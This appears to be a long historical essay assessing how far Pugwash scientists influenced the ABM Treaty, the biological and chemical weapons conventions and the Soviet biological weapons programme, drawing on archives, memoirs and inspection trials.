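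If the scientists did persuade the Soviet government, it took them longer. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the case against missile defence to the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin. He rejected it angrily. Three years after Udaipur, Kosygin either had not heard the scientists' argument or did not believe it, so any influence on him must have come later. At a conference that same year, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits while a Soviet military official opposed them, and the disagreement attracted the political leadership's attention. Soviet officials attended the study group in December.

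The United States and the Soviet Union opened formal arms talks in 1969 and signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. The treaty allowed each side to defend only two sites against missiles: its capital and one field of long-range missiles. A 1974 agreement reduced the limit to one site each. The treaty stayed in force for nearly 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### How strong is the case for influence?

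Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), made the fullest case that scientists influenced Soviet policy. According to Rani's summary, he argues that Pugwash scientists had personal and institutional connections to the small group of men, including Kosygin and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, who took the decisions that led to the treaty. In this account, leaders became familiar with the case against missile defence in the years when these scientists were making it, and by the time of the talks Soviet representatives were using it themselves, in private as well as in public. Von Hippel, an American physicist active in later contacts, gives a similar account in *Arms control physics*. He names Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, as the two who helped persuade their government.

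Bernd Kubbig (1996), in a study for the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), credits Pugwash and the Doty group with radically changing Moscow's position on missile defence and calls them an epistemic community.

The evidence is weakest on whether the scientists influenced Soviet leaders. Rani found only very limited evidence that scientists appealed to leaders directly. That doesn't show that such appeals were rare, because very little evidence survives about any advice that Soviet leaders received on arms control. But the Soviet use of American language is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, since a negotiator who wants a deal has good reason to use the other side's terms, whatever he believes. Soviet leaders could also have learned the argument from American officials such as McNamara.

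Technical failure is the most serious rival explanation. Soviet projects had gone badly and, according to internal assessments, the technology was unworkable. If Brezhnev and Kosygin accepted those assessments, they could lose almost nothing by giving up missile defence and gain a diplomatic success they badly wanted, without needing any theory of strategic stability. Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view that leaders still hoped missile defence would work and needed a further reason to give it up.

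If the two accounts are equally likely and scientists could have been decisive only in the second, the chance that they were decisive is at most one in two. It should be somewhat lower, because even in the second account the leaders might have learned the argument from somebody else. Rani nevertheless calls the case a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy. A commenter on the study reasonably objected that this was hard to reconcile with an even chance that the leaders would have agreed to limits anyway. A fair chance that these meetings mattered may be reason enough to fund more of them, but it does not establish that they changed the outcome.

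Satellites made the agreement easier too. Missile defences need large radars and launch sites, which each side could photograph from orbit, so neither had to admit inspectors, an issue that had been a major obstacle to a full test ban. The bargain within the Nixon administration also helped.

The treaty also restrained less than its reputation suggests. In 1972 neither country planned to build a defence against a full-scale attack by the other, so the treaty mostly banned work that neither was about to start. The American stockpile of warheads grew a little further and then declined slightly, while the Soviet stockpile kept growing fast. Rani doubts that the Soviet stockpile would have grown much faster without the treaty, and thinks the treaty's main benefit was political, because it improved relations and made later talks easier.

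### American instruments in Kazakhstan

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop missile defences, some of them based in space. Evgenii Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy, responded by organising a committee of Soviet scientists to work with American colleagues. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms*, in Physics Today, recounts that Velikhov's deputy, Roald Sagdeev, led studies that advised the Soviet Union not to copy SDI and to rely on much cheaper countermeasures. This advice against building a system was based on cost as much as on stability.

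The committee's contacts also helped revive the idea of monitoring nuclear tests from inside the country conducting them. Pauling (1961), an American chemist who had signed Russell's manifesto, suggested in a letter that December that the Soviet government invite British and American seismologists to work at its seismic stations. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy signed an agreement for something similar in May 1986. American seismologists set up instruments near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan that summer, and Soviet scientists were to do the same near the American site in Nevada.

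A private group had obtained access that American diplomats had sought for decades. The project showed that foreign scientists could work close to a secret Soviet test site, which weakened the argument that Moscow would never allow such access. Someone in Moscow had to overrule the military for the project to go ahead, and Velikhov was well placed to ask Gorbachev.

The project is harder to connect with restraint in testing. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, nine months before the agreement, so the agreement cannot explain that decision. It may have given him a reason to extend the pause, which he did again in August 1986. But the United States kept testing throughout, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. In the chain from contact to lasting practice, the scientists met, agreed and won over one government, but the other declined to join.

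Gorbachev was also becoming more willing to accept inspection in general. In September 1986 his government agreed to inspections of military exercises in Europe, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for inspections of missile bases. The seismologists might have encouraged this change, or they might have got their permission because of it. In 1988 the two governments ran an official joint experiment in measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The private project had shown that such work was practical, so it could plausibly have influenced the governments, but they also had their own reason for the experiment because they had treaties to verify.

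By most estimates, the world's stockpile of nuclear warheads peaked at more than 60,000 in 1986, nearly three decades after the first Pugwash meeting. By then, scientists had helped to put some limits on testing and possibly on missile defence, but the United States and the Soviet Union had kept building the weapons that had alarmed the scientists.

### Was Pugwash a Soviet instrument?

Many Western officials thought Pugwash served Soviet interests. Critics called the participants "stooges" and Pugwash a communist front, and in 1961 the staff of the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published a hostile analysis of the conferences. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) point out in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that Soviet hard-liners made the opposite accusation, that Pugwash served Western imperialism.

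The organisers responded mainly by being careful about whom they associated with. They broke with Eaton and invited Western scientists from the right as well as the left, including some with ties to government. They also avoided the word "peace" where they could, because the Soviet Union had claimed it for its propaganda. The physicist Eric Burhop, who had helped organise the first conference, stepped back because he feared his left-wing commitments would harm its reputation.

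The suspicion had some basis. The Soviet government hoped to use Pugwash to promote its foreign policy, and tried to control what its delegates said there, with mixed success. Western governments were also involved. At times American delegates kept in close contact with the White House, which made them more credible to their Soviet counterparts. In the early 1960s the State Department barred members of an official disarmament advisory board from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

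On missile defence, however, the ideas travelled from West to East, and Soviet scientists came to argue against a programme that their own military wanted. That would be odd in a front organisation. The treaty may also have suited Moscow, because the United States was likely to build the better defences. That would explain why Soviet leaders accepted limits, but it would not make the Americans who proposed them dupes, since they thought the limits were good for both countries.

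### What the historians disagree about

Kraft and colleagues think Pugwash arguably affected the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may have affected policy directly. But they are more interested than Evangelista in how governments used the conferences. Their special issue and a later volume edited by Kraft and Sachse go country by country and show that scientists' freedom to act depended on their state. The Chinese government used Pugwash to improve its image while it was developing nuclear weapons. Austria's government supported early meetings as part of a plan to make Vienna a centre of nuclear diplomacy. Political crises, such as the 1960 shooting down of an American U-2 spy plane, exposed national loyalties that Rotblat meant to deny with his phrase "nobody but ourselves".

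These findings limit how far Evangelista's case extends, but they don't contradict it. He studied the country where a few well-placed scientists could reach the leadership, on issues where they had something to offer. His case doesn't show that Pugwash had comparable influence in London, Tokyo or Beijing.

The historians also disagree about what Pugwash was. Kubbig's term "epistemic community" fits the conferences as a whole poorly, and Kraft and colleagues think they were more like an international non-governmental organisation. Haas's definition requires members of an epistemic community to share a policy aim, and the Pugwash participants did not. In the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates took nuclear deterrence as the starting point for discussion, while Japanese participants wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and objected to deterrence in principle. The Doty group fits the definition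 better, at least after its Soviet members had accepted the case against missile defence. This suggests that the large conferences mattered mostly because they helped members of smaller, more like-minded groups find each other.

### What participants' memoirs can prove

Because the meetings were private, participants are often the only witnesses to what people said. Their recollections are good evidence of who met, which arguments they used and who resisted. If two Americans separately remember the same Soviet scientist changing his mind, that is stronger evidence than one memory, but both would have liked to think they had persuaded him.

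Participants are much worse witnesses to decisions made in meetings they did not attend. Von Hippel could know what Artsimovich and Millionshchikov argued for, but not what Brezhnev thought when he heard it. Memoirs also suffer from selection bias, since scientists whose advice had no effect have less reason to write about it. Henry Kissinger and Gorbachev both acknowledged the value of Pugwash, but their praise is weak evidence of its influence because politicians can easily thank scientists whether or not their advice mattered.

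Documents written at the time can be just as self-serving. Pugwash (1964) told readers of its newsletter that there was "little doubt" its discussions had inspired a Soviet disarmament proposal. In September 1972 Millionshchikov drafted a report for the Soviet Academy on Pugwash's first 15 years. Slides published by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, reproduce his list of agreements that he said had grown out of Pugwash proposals, including the test ban, the ABM Treaty and four others. Evangelista, who found the report in a Moscow archive, considers it particularly valuable but notes that Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support. The report is strong evidence that he expected his superiors to value influence on treaties, but weaker evidence that Pugwash influenced any.

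Evangelista also worked in the archives of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Soviet foreign ministry. *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (Russian Peace and Democracy, 1994), a set of interview notes, records his view that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. For the ABM Treaty, the most useful discovery would be a record of how effective Brezhnev and Kosygin considered their own missile defences in 1968 and 1969. If they had already given up on the system, the scientists were arguing for a concession that their leaders were ready to make.

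## Archives and memoirs: Pugwash and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further than the nuclear agreements of its time by banning its members from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons or toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Scientists in the Pugwash network had worked towards such a ban since 1959, and declassified papers link one of them to the American decision that cleared the way for it. There is less evidence that Pugwash influenced Britain's part in the treaty, and less again for the Soviet Union's.

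*Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* (Perry Robinson, 1998) is the fullest account from inside the network. Perry Robinson was a British chemist who joined the work in 1968 and stayed in the field until his death in 2020. Pringle (2021) calls him a world authority on these weapons. But he was assessing the work of a movement he belonged to, under a Pugwash rule against disclosing who said what, and he called his conclusions "tentative and provisional".

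### The 1959 conference

In August 1959 Cyrus Eaton paid for 26 people to meet at Pugwash and discuss chemical and biological weapons. Perry Robinson considers the meeting the first international conference of the Cold War at which scientists in relevant fields from both blocs discussed these weapons. The US Army Chemical Corps was then trying to convince Congress and the press that such weapons were effective and humane.

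The Soviet participant Mikhail Dubinin, a chemist long involved in his country's preparations for chemical warfare, was surprisingly open and gave an estimate of the lethal dose of a new type of nerve agent. Western governments still classified even the chemical identity of these agents, and the US Army did not publish its own estimate for some 20 years. Moscow may well have approved the disclosure, since the Soviet group included an official whom Pugwash members generally took for a KGB officer.

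The conference's statement, published in *Nature* as *Pugwash International Conference of Scientists* (Thibault, Lwoff and colleagues, 1959), warned that any nation might produce such weapons. It called inspection "incomparably more difficult" for them than for nuclear weapons. The scientists therefore recommended instead that every state join the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession, and that governments stop keeping microbiological research secret.

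Pugwash did little more on the subject for several years. In 1962 one of its working groups agreed that the procedures planned for nuclear disarmament would also be enough to eliminate biological weapons. Perry Robinson later found this astonishing. He thought physicists had too much influence on how Pugwash approached arms control.

### From a beach in Dubrovnik to SIPRI

The biologists got their own group after a conference in Dubrovnik in September 1963. Two Czechoslovak scientists, Ivan Málek and Karel Raska, presented a paper warning that biological weapons were easier to obtain than nuclear ones and very hard to defend against. Several participants continued the discussion on the beach, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had spent the summer studying biological weapons at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He had recently visited the Western European Union,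 an alliance whose inspectors checked laboratories in its mainland member states for forbidden weapons work. The participants on the beach wondered whether a few Western, Eastern and non-aligned countries could try something similar together.

Pugwash set up a Study Group on Biological Warfare the following year to work out how. The group drew heavily on smaller European states because an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union would not be enough if many countries could make these weapons.

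Research of this kind took more time and money than busy professors had. Sweden was planning a peace research institute and had asked Pugwash, among others, for advice. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) opened in July 1966, with funds from the Swedish parliament, and soon took over the study group's projects. By 1970 so many of the group's members were working with SIPRI that the group stopped meeting separately. Its seven meetings had involved 64 people from 16 countries.

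SIPRI also compiled a six-volume study of chemical and biological warfare for diplomats whose governments could not do such research themselves. In late 1968, it began giving draft chapters to delegations at the Geneva disarmament talks. Perry Robinson thinks these drafts had more practical influence on the talks than the finished books, which came out between 1971 and 1975.

### Inspecting fourteen laboratories

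The study group began with trial visits to four laboratories, in Stockholm, Copenhagen, Vienna and Prague. SIPRI then approached 22 non-secret laboratories and factories in nine European countries. Fourteen took part during 1968 and the first half of 1969.

SIPRI's *Technical Aspects of Early Warning and Verification* (1975) describes how the visits worked. Two scientists and a secretary usually came for a day or two. They went through a questionnaire with the director, covering staff, equipment, vaccinations and the quantities of microbes grown, and then toured the building and talked to the workers. They wanted to know whether such a facility could secretly produce 10 kilograms of microbial paste. SIPRI first considered this a militarily useful quantity but later judged it far too low.

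Access was often harder to arrange than the inspection itself, so laboratories knew weeks or months ahead who was coming. Some visas, for both Eastern and Western countries, arrived only hours before an inspector was due to leave. One factory in a neutral country refused because national law forbade the visit, and an East European laboratory accepted and then withdrew. SIPRI admitted that it had chosen "rather easy cases" where its people had personal contacts.

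The best test would have been for one team to hide production in a laboratory while another looked for it. SIPRI estimated that this would cost about $100,000, compared with about $11,000 for the whole project, and gave up the idea. Instead it asked 77 scientists how likely a visit would be to expose hidden production. It told them to assume that the inspectors had already visited five times, had full records and came unannounced. Fifty-one gave a figure, and the average was about one in two. Scientists who had not taken part in the visits were more pessimistic than those who had.

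That figure is an average of guesses, but it can still illustrate how repeated visits might add up. SIPRI sketched a scheme in which inspectors would throw a die for each laboratory twice a year. The riskiest laboratories would have a five in six chance of a visit each time, and the least risky a one in six chance. If every visit had an even chance of exposing a cheat, independently of earlier visits, a cheat in the riskiest group would have an 88 percent chance of exposure within two years, and one in the least risky group a 29 percent chance. The real chances would probably be lower, because a laboratory that had fooled inspectors once would have learned something about how to do it again.

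The inspectors would have had one advantage because biological weapons spoil. SIPRI cited half-lives of three to six months for most agents, even under refrigeration. A stock with a half-life of four months loses seven-eighths of its potency in a year. A state that wanted a usable arsenal would therefore have to keep producing agents, and inspectors might catch it doing so.

A bigger problem with the experiment was that it covered only sites whose owners were willing to show them. SIPRI thought a state was more likely to make biological weapons in a completely isolated plant than as a sideline to civilian work, and the visits could not show whether anyone would find one. It concluded cautiously that "a substantial measure of on-site verification would be possible" if inspectors had good records, free access to sites and staff, and either short-notice visits or a permanent presence.

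### One treaty or two

In October 1965 the study group decided to leave chemical weapons out of its work because it thought they were too well established for a treaty to limit them soon, whereas biological weapons were still at an earlier stage. Six months before, some of its members had helped argue the opposite in a working group at a Pugwash conference in Venice. That group had described the agents as a continuous spectrum, from those that briefly disable to those that kill, and argued that if states got used to one kind, restraint might break down for all of them.

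SIPRI adopted the Venice view. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and SIPRI feared that a treaty on biological weapons alone would amount to condoning this. Its stance gave it a reputation for being anti-Western.

Britain proposed the separation formally, first in working papers and then in a draft convention presented in 1969. Barbara Castle, a fellow minister, wrote in her diary that Fred Mulley, the minister responsible, told the cabinet in July 1968 that progress on chemical weapons was hard because the United States refused to ratify the Geneva Protocol. Britain hoped the Americans would find it harder to stay out of the Protocol once they had joined a biological treaty. The United States ratified both in 1975.

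Perry Robinson reports that British ministers in touch with SIPRI had heard about the trial inspections and were encouraged to back the plan. He was organising a symposium for SIPRI that summer, so he was in a position to know. But Mulley's recorded argument was about American policy, and many of SIPRI's visits had not yet taken place when he made it. Perry Robinson also credits Pugwash with promoting the separation at several levels, "including that of SIPRI", even though SIPRI publicly opposed it. If members of a network argue for both options, some of them will have supported whichever one a government chooses. The British draft is therefore good evidence that the network had access to a minister, but not that it changed his mind.

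### Nixon renounces biological weapons

The American decision is much better documented, and Wampler (2001) published many of the declassified documents in *The September 11th Sourcebooks*. On 30 April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, for a study of chemical and biological warfare policy because he expected criticism of it to grow. Meselson writes in *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare* that he briefed senators on these weapons behind closed doors the same day. Kissinger ordered the study in May.

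That summer the president's science advisers recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. Minutes from the Nixon Library (2019) show that officials then had to rework their draft report to treat biological and chemical weapons separately and present the British draft convention as a specific policy question. On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and keep only defensive research. He also supported the aims of the British draft.

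Meselson was the main link to Pugwash. In May 1967 Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, attended a Pugwash workshop on European security in Mariánské Lázně, Czechoslovakia, while the biological study group was meeting there. Meselson introduced him to the case for controlling biological weapons, and Perry Robinson calls this Kissinger's first exposure to serious thinking on the subject. After Kissinger entered the White House, Meselson sent him studies arguing that the weapons were very risky and of limited use. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Decisions 1969-1970* also lists unpublished articles Meselson wrote for Kissinger.

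The documents connect a leading member of the study group with the official who ran the review, which is better evidence than survives in the case of Soviet missile defence. They do not show that the decision depended on the network. Kissinger and Meselson were Harvard colleagues and could have had the same conversation in the United States. Meselson had also begun studying biological weapons before the Dubrovnik meeting, while working for the US government. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, so their accounts cannot settle the question.

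Officials also had reasons of their own. Tucker (2002), in *A Farewell to Germs*, looks for the explanation in the administration's decision-making, which included doubts about the weapons' military value. Laird wanted to keep only defensive research and guard against technological surprise. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* records that he also told his staff to stop lumping chemical and biological programmes together. If the Pentagon already doubted that biological weapons were worth having, Meselson was supplying arguments for something it was willing to do.

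*Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, offers almost the opposite explanation. Secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a massive scale, and planners may have feared that poor countries would acquire them as a cheap answer to American nuclear weapons. If so, Nixon gave them up partly to mislead others into thinking they were not worth the effort. The article also points to criticism of the American use of herbicides in Vietnam.

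The fear that biological weapons would spread was also one of the study group's main arguments. In 1964 its founders warned that developing them would increase the number of countries capable of mass destruction, which a nuclear power had an obvious interest in preventing. Scientists may have made American officials aware of this interest, as Haas's theory would suggest, or the officials may have seen it for themselves. Wampler's documents show when the main recommendations arrived, but not where each official first encountered the idea.

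Pugwash scientists had also objected to tear gas and herbicides, but American forces were using both in Vietnam, and Nixon's decision did not end their use. The scientists' advice succeeded only on weapons that the military could do without.

Nixon gave up toxins as well in February 1970. Statecraft's *How to ban biological weapons* says he did so "because of one man", Meselson. That is probably too strong, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought only one toxin in the American programme was worth further research, one that made its victims ill but didn't usually kill them.

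The United States carried out most, but not all, of what Nixon had promised. A Senate investigation in 1975 found that the CIA had kept a small secret stock of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. Nixon's order also allowed whatever offensive research was necessary for defence, a limit that outsiders would struggle to verify. In *Research and Development in (C)BW*, a study he had begun at SIPRI in 1969–70, Leitenberg (1984) examined whether anyone could tell offensive research from defensive research.

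### The Soviet Union agrees, without inspections

The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons until March 1971, when it proposed a treaty on biological weapons and toxins alone. The convention opened for signature in April 1972.

There is little sign that an East-West network of scientists mattered here, where it might have been expected to matter most. Perry Robinson names contacts with Kissinger and Mulley but no comparable contact with the Soviet leadership. Soviet scientists took part in some discussions of inspection methods, and one worked in Stockholm on the rapid detection of microbes. But the trial visits left out both superpowers, and the study group's steering committee had no Soviet member until 1974. On missile defence, by contrast, two senior Soviet scientists had argued the case at home.

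Moscow also had a simpler reason to agree, since the Americans had already given up their biological weapons and a treaty would help hold them to it. The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after signing, which makes it even harder to believe that scientists had persuaded its leaders that such weapons were useless or too dangerous to keep.

The convention has almost no way to check whether members comply. By February 1971, when Pugwash held a symposium in Geneva on detecting microbes quickly, the negotiating governments were already deciding to do without serious verification. Perry Robinson says that Washington and Moscow accepted this for quite different reasons, but he does not state them. The Americans had renounced their own weapons without asking for anything in return, so they probably saw little reason to delay a treaty over inspections. The Soviet government had long treated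 foreign inspectors as spies, and it also had a weapons programme to protect.

The trial visits helped supporters of inspection only modestly. They were evidence against the claim that verification was technically impossible under any circumstances, but a government that did not want inspectors could still cite the one-in-two estimate or what the Pugwash scientists had said in 1959. It could also refuse visas, a problem that SIPRI considered political and outside its project.

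The convention's members later added voluntary measures to build confidence, and in 1995 they began to negotiate binding ones. The United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001, saying it doubted the draft would expose cheating and worried that it would put commercial secrets and defensive research at risk. Pugwash's *Chemical and biological weapons* reports that a working group on strengthening the convention has since reached its ninth session.

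### Why chemical weapons got inspectors

The 1972 convention obliged its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. Pugwash formed a new study group for this purpose in 1974, and 312 people from 38 countries took part in its 25 meetings over 18 years. The meetings continued when official talks made no progress. The group held its ninth workshop in Geneva shortly before Pugwash reported in its April 1982 newsletter that American-Soviet negotiations were at a standstill.

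The new group used the same approach as the old one. It organised trial inspections of chemical facilities in West Germany, the United States, Sweden, Switzerland and East Germany between 1977 and 1987, and governments later ran their own. It also discussed phosphorus accountancy, a method American researchers had developed for their government. Nerve agents contain phosphorus, so if a country's factories use more of it than their known products can account for, the excess needs explaining. Similar accounting would not reveal the production of microbes, because a producer can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample.

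The study group's most specific claim to influence concerns thiodiglycol, a textile-industry chemical that Iraq had bought to make mustard gas. The group and SIPRI traced how companies worldwide made and used it, to compare rival proposals for preventing its diversion to weapons. Perry Robinson says the results affected the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. The effect he describes is small, but historians could check it by comparing successive drafts of the treaty with the date of the study.

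Governments completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 and opened it for signature in January 1993. It provides for inspections, including of private industry, by an international organisation in The Hague.

Scientists carried out trial visits and wrote technical papers for both treaties, so their efforts alone cannot explain why only the chemical treaty got inspectors. By the late 1980s the Soviet Union had accepted inspections in other agreements, which it had not done in 1972. Chemical production was also easier to trace. But the chemical group had far more time and used some of it to win over the companies that inspectors would have to visit. Perry Robinson thinks industry might have cooperated anyway, but more slowly and with more conflict.

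He also credits Pugwash with helping to make a chemical treaty respectable among Western officials, many of whom had mocked the idea in the late 1960s. By the end, the scientists' influence is hard to separate from the governments' own work. When the negotiators agreed on a text in 1992, national delegates outnumbered the study group's traditional participants at its workshops.

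## A case of failure: the Soviet biological weapons programme after 1972

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and then built the world's largest biological weapons programme, which some leading Soviet biologists had asked for. The Soviet documents are still classified, so most of what historians know comes from scientists who left the programme or talked about it later.

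Three of these witnesses matter most. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, who was second in command of Biopreparat, the programme's nominally civilian arm, left for the United States in 1992. Igor Domaradsky, another Biopreparat scientist, published a memoir. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed former weapons scientists for a history published in 2012, which can be used to check all three accounts. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) draws on that history to explain why the Soviet Union expanded its programme just as the United States was closing its own.

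### The biologists' proposal

The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but Domaradsky recalled that by the late 1960s the work was producing so little that the military command considered ending it. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons made biological weapons unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak, because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin and then Khrushchev to suppress genetics. The suppression ended after 1964, but in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology.

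Yuri Ovchinnikov, a protein chemist, became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and soon afterwards a scientific adviser to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. According to Pasechnik, Ovchinnikov wrote to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to use the new biotechnology for weapons. He reportedly modelled his appeal on a physicist's letter to Stalin proposing a nuclear programme. Pasechnik was sure that Ovchinnikov had first won the support of senior academicians, including the Academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh.

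This evidence is second-hand. Pasechnik never read the memorandum and knew of it from friends in the Academy. Nearly all the other scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the decisive figure, but they lacked the clearance to know how leaders made such decisions. Ovchinnikov had died in 1988, and people who had made illegal weapons may have found it convenient to blame a dead man. But a later director of Ovchinnikov's institute, who wanted to praise him, also said that he had convinced the leadership, though of the need for "biosecurity programs". Since admirers and former weapons makers tell much the same story, its main points are probably correct.

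Ovchinnikov needed an ally in the armed forces because the Politburo left most decisions about weapons to the General Staff. He found one in General Yefim Smirnov, the physician who ran the military's biological programme and whom Domaradsky called "our apologist for biological warfare". The plan may also have suited the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that better relations with the West were a temporary expedient and that large military programmes would continue. The biologists gave Smirnov a reason to expand a programme that other officers wanted to close, but they were not forcing weapons on a reluctant state.

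Ovchinnikov did much of what Haas expects influential experts to do. He explained an unfamiliar technology to leaders who could not judge it for themselves, and the organisation he helped to create outlived him. Haas's theory describes how experts gain influence, but does not predict that they will use that influence to restrain research.

### Biopreparat and its cover stories

A secret decree of 1971 ordered military work on biotechnology and the creation of Biopreparat. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, an obituary of Pasechnik, dates the organisation to 1973. A separate decree in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. Biopreparat took its orders from a directorate of the defence ministry, but it looked like part of this civilian effort. Soviet officials called such a cover a "legend". This one was believable because the country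 already had a large industry that used microbes to make drugs and food supplements.

Estimates of the programme's size differ, partly because they count different things. Alibek told Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999) that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees at 40 facilities, and that Biopreparat made up over half of the programme. If he was right on both points, the programme employed fewer than 64,000 people. Wright's Guardian obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001), reports that Pasechnik described an organisation with "several thousand" scientists and technicians. The two figures are compatible if most of Alibek's employees were guards, clerks, builders and production workers, but neither man's account settles whether they were. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories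 working under civilian cover. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* also gives about 50 centres but adds that some worked on weapons only part of the time.

The programme worked on the microbes that cause anthrax, plague, tularaemia, glanders, smallpox and Marburg virus disease, among others. It also developed weapons against crops and livestock, including foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest. It genetically altered some of its strains, and some resisted antibiotics.

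The secrecy was stricter than for nuclear weapons, because the Soviet Union could admit to having those. Pasechnik's laboratory was officially developing vaccines and ways to protect crops. People who learned that this was untrue still knew only their own part of the work. The scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed could only guess how the military meant to use what they made. Few officers on the General Staff knew about the programme. American researchers questioned senior Soviet military planners between 1990 and 1993, and Zilinskas found that the word "biological" never appears in the two volumes that resulted. Soviet diplomats who denied any violation may well have believed their own denials, which would have made them more convincing.

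### Why the norm did not bind

Biologists in the Pugwash network had argued since 1959 that nobody should use their science to spread disease, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention made this view international law. Thousands of Soviet specialists worked on biological weapons anyway. They may not have known the purpose of their work, or may have thought the Americans were doing the same. They also stood to gain by taking part and perhaps had reason to fear refusing.

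Ignorance explains how some of them were recruited. When Pasechnik became director of his institute in 1974, he thought its work was entirely civilian, according to *Vladimir Pasechnik*, an obituary in The Times of London. He realised the truth only once his laboratory was running. But he stayed until 1989, and in the mid-1980s his institute worked on a process involving a deadlier strain of plague that another Biopreparat unit had developed. Alibek developed weapons for nearly twenty years. Most scientists in the secret laboratories could not have remained ignorant for long either, because the KGB gave them briefings that justified the work as a response to American weapons.

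The best evidence that **suspicion of the United States** mattered comes from the KGB briefings, which every scientist from the secret laboratories whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had been required to attend. The KGB told them that the United States was still researching offensive weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some thought this a crude appeal to patriotism. Others may have believed it, and they had little other information. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that he had seen them only superficially. In 1970 an American military journal had published an article speculating about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. A Soviet journal would hardly have printed such a piece without official approval, so Soviet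 officers could easily have read the American article as a sign of American policy.

According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas think the false belief that the American programme had continued led the Soviet Union at least to make more anthrax, and possibly to expand that part of its own programme enormously. Many people held the belief sincerely, but Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended. The belief was useful to the few who knew it was false, because Soviet military intelligence regularly exaggerated American strength, which helped generals obtain money for the weapons they wanted.

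Such suspicion makes it hard for a state to convince its rival that it has stopped the work. Honest contact with American biologists might have reassured some of the Soviet scientists, but the state controlled whom they met. Petrovsky's visit also suggests that showing people an empty building provides limited reassurance, since Soviet officials could reply, as Russian officials later did, that the Americans had moved the work to universities and companies.

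The need for money and the wish to rebuild genetics best explain why the programme's scientific sponsors wanted it. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine, but several scientists told him that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological weapons and saw them as a way to gain influence and direct funds to colleagues he favoured. Soviet biologists had lost decades to Lysenko and feared falling further behind the West. A norm against weapons work would have cut them off from the patron most likely to pay for modern laboratories. The fusion physicist Lev Artsimovich, by contrast, could argue against missile defence without risking his own field's funding.

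There is weaker evidence that **fear** made scientists take part. Under Stalin the secret police had arrested microbiologists and put some of them to work in prison laboratories, where a few chose to stay after their release. By the 1970s the terror had ended, but party committees still approved appointments down to the heads of laboratories, so anyone who objected could expect to damage their career. Pasechnik got out only by defecting, and Alibek left after the Soviet state had collapsed. Zilinskas mentions nobody punished for refusing such work in the 1970s, perhaps because few people refused or because refusals left no record. Fear also cannot explain why Ovchinnikov took part, since he volunteered.

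Contact with Western scientists did not prevent any of this and may have contributed to it. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov probably learned about the new genetics from his many contacts in the West. Soon after the Second World War, the American bacteriologist Theodor Rosebury published an article and a book warning about biological warfare. Some former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that these publications did more than anything else to persuade Moscow to strengthen its programme in the 1950s.

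### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. The city contained a military microbiology facility, Compound 19. When the US embassy asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet government replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals. American agencies maintained that people had inhaled spores that escaped from the military site.

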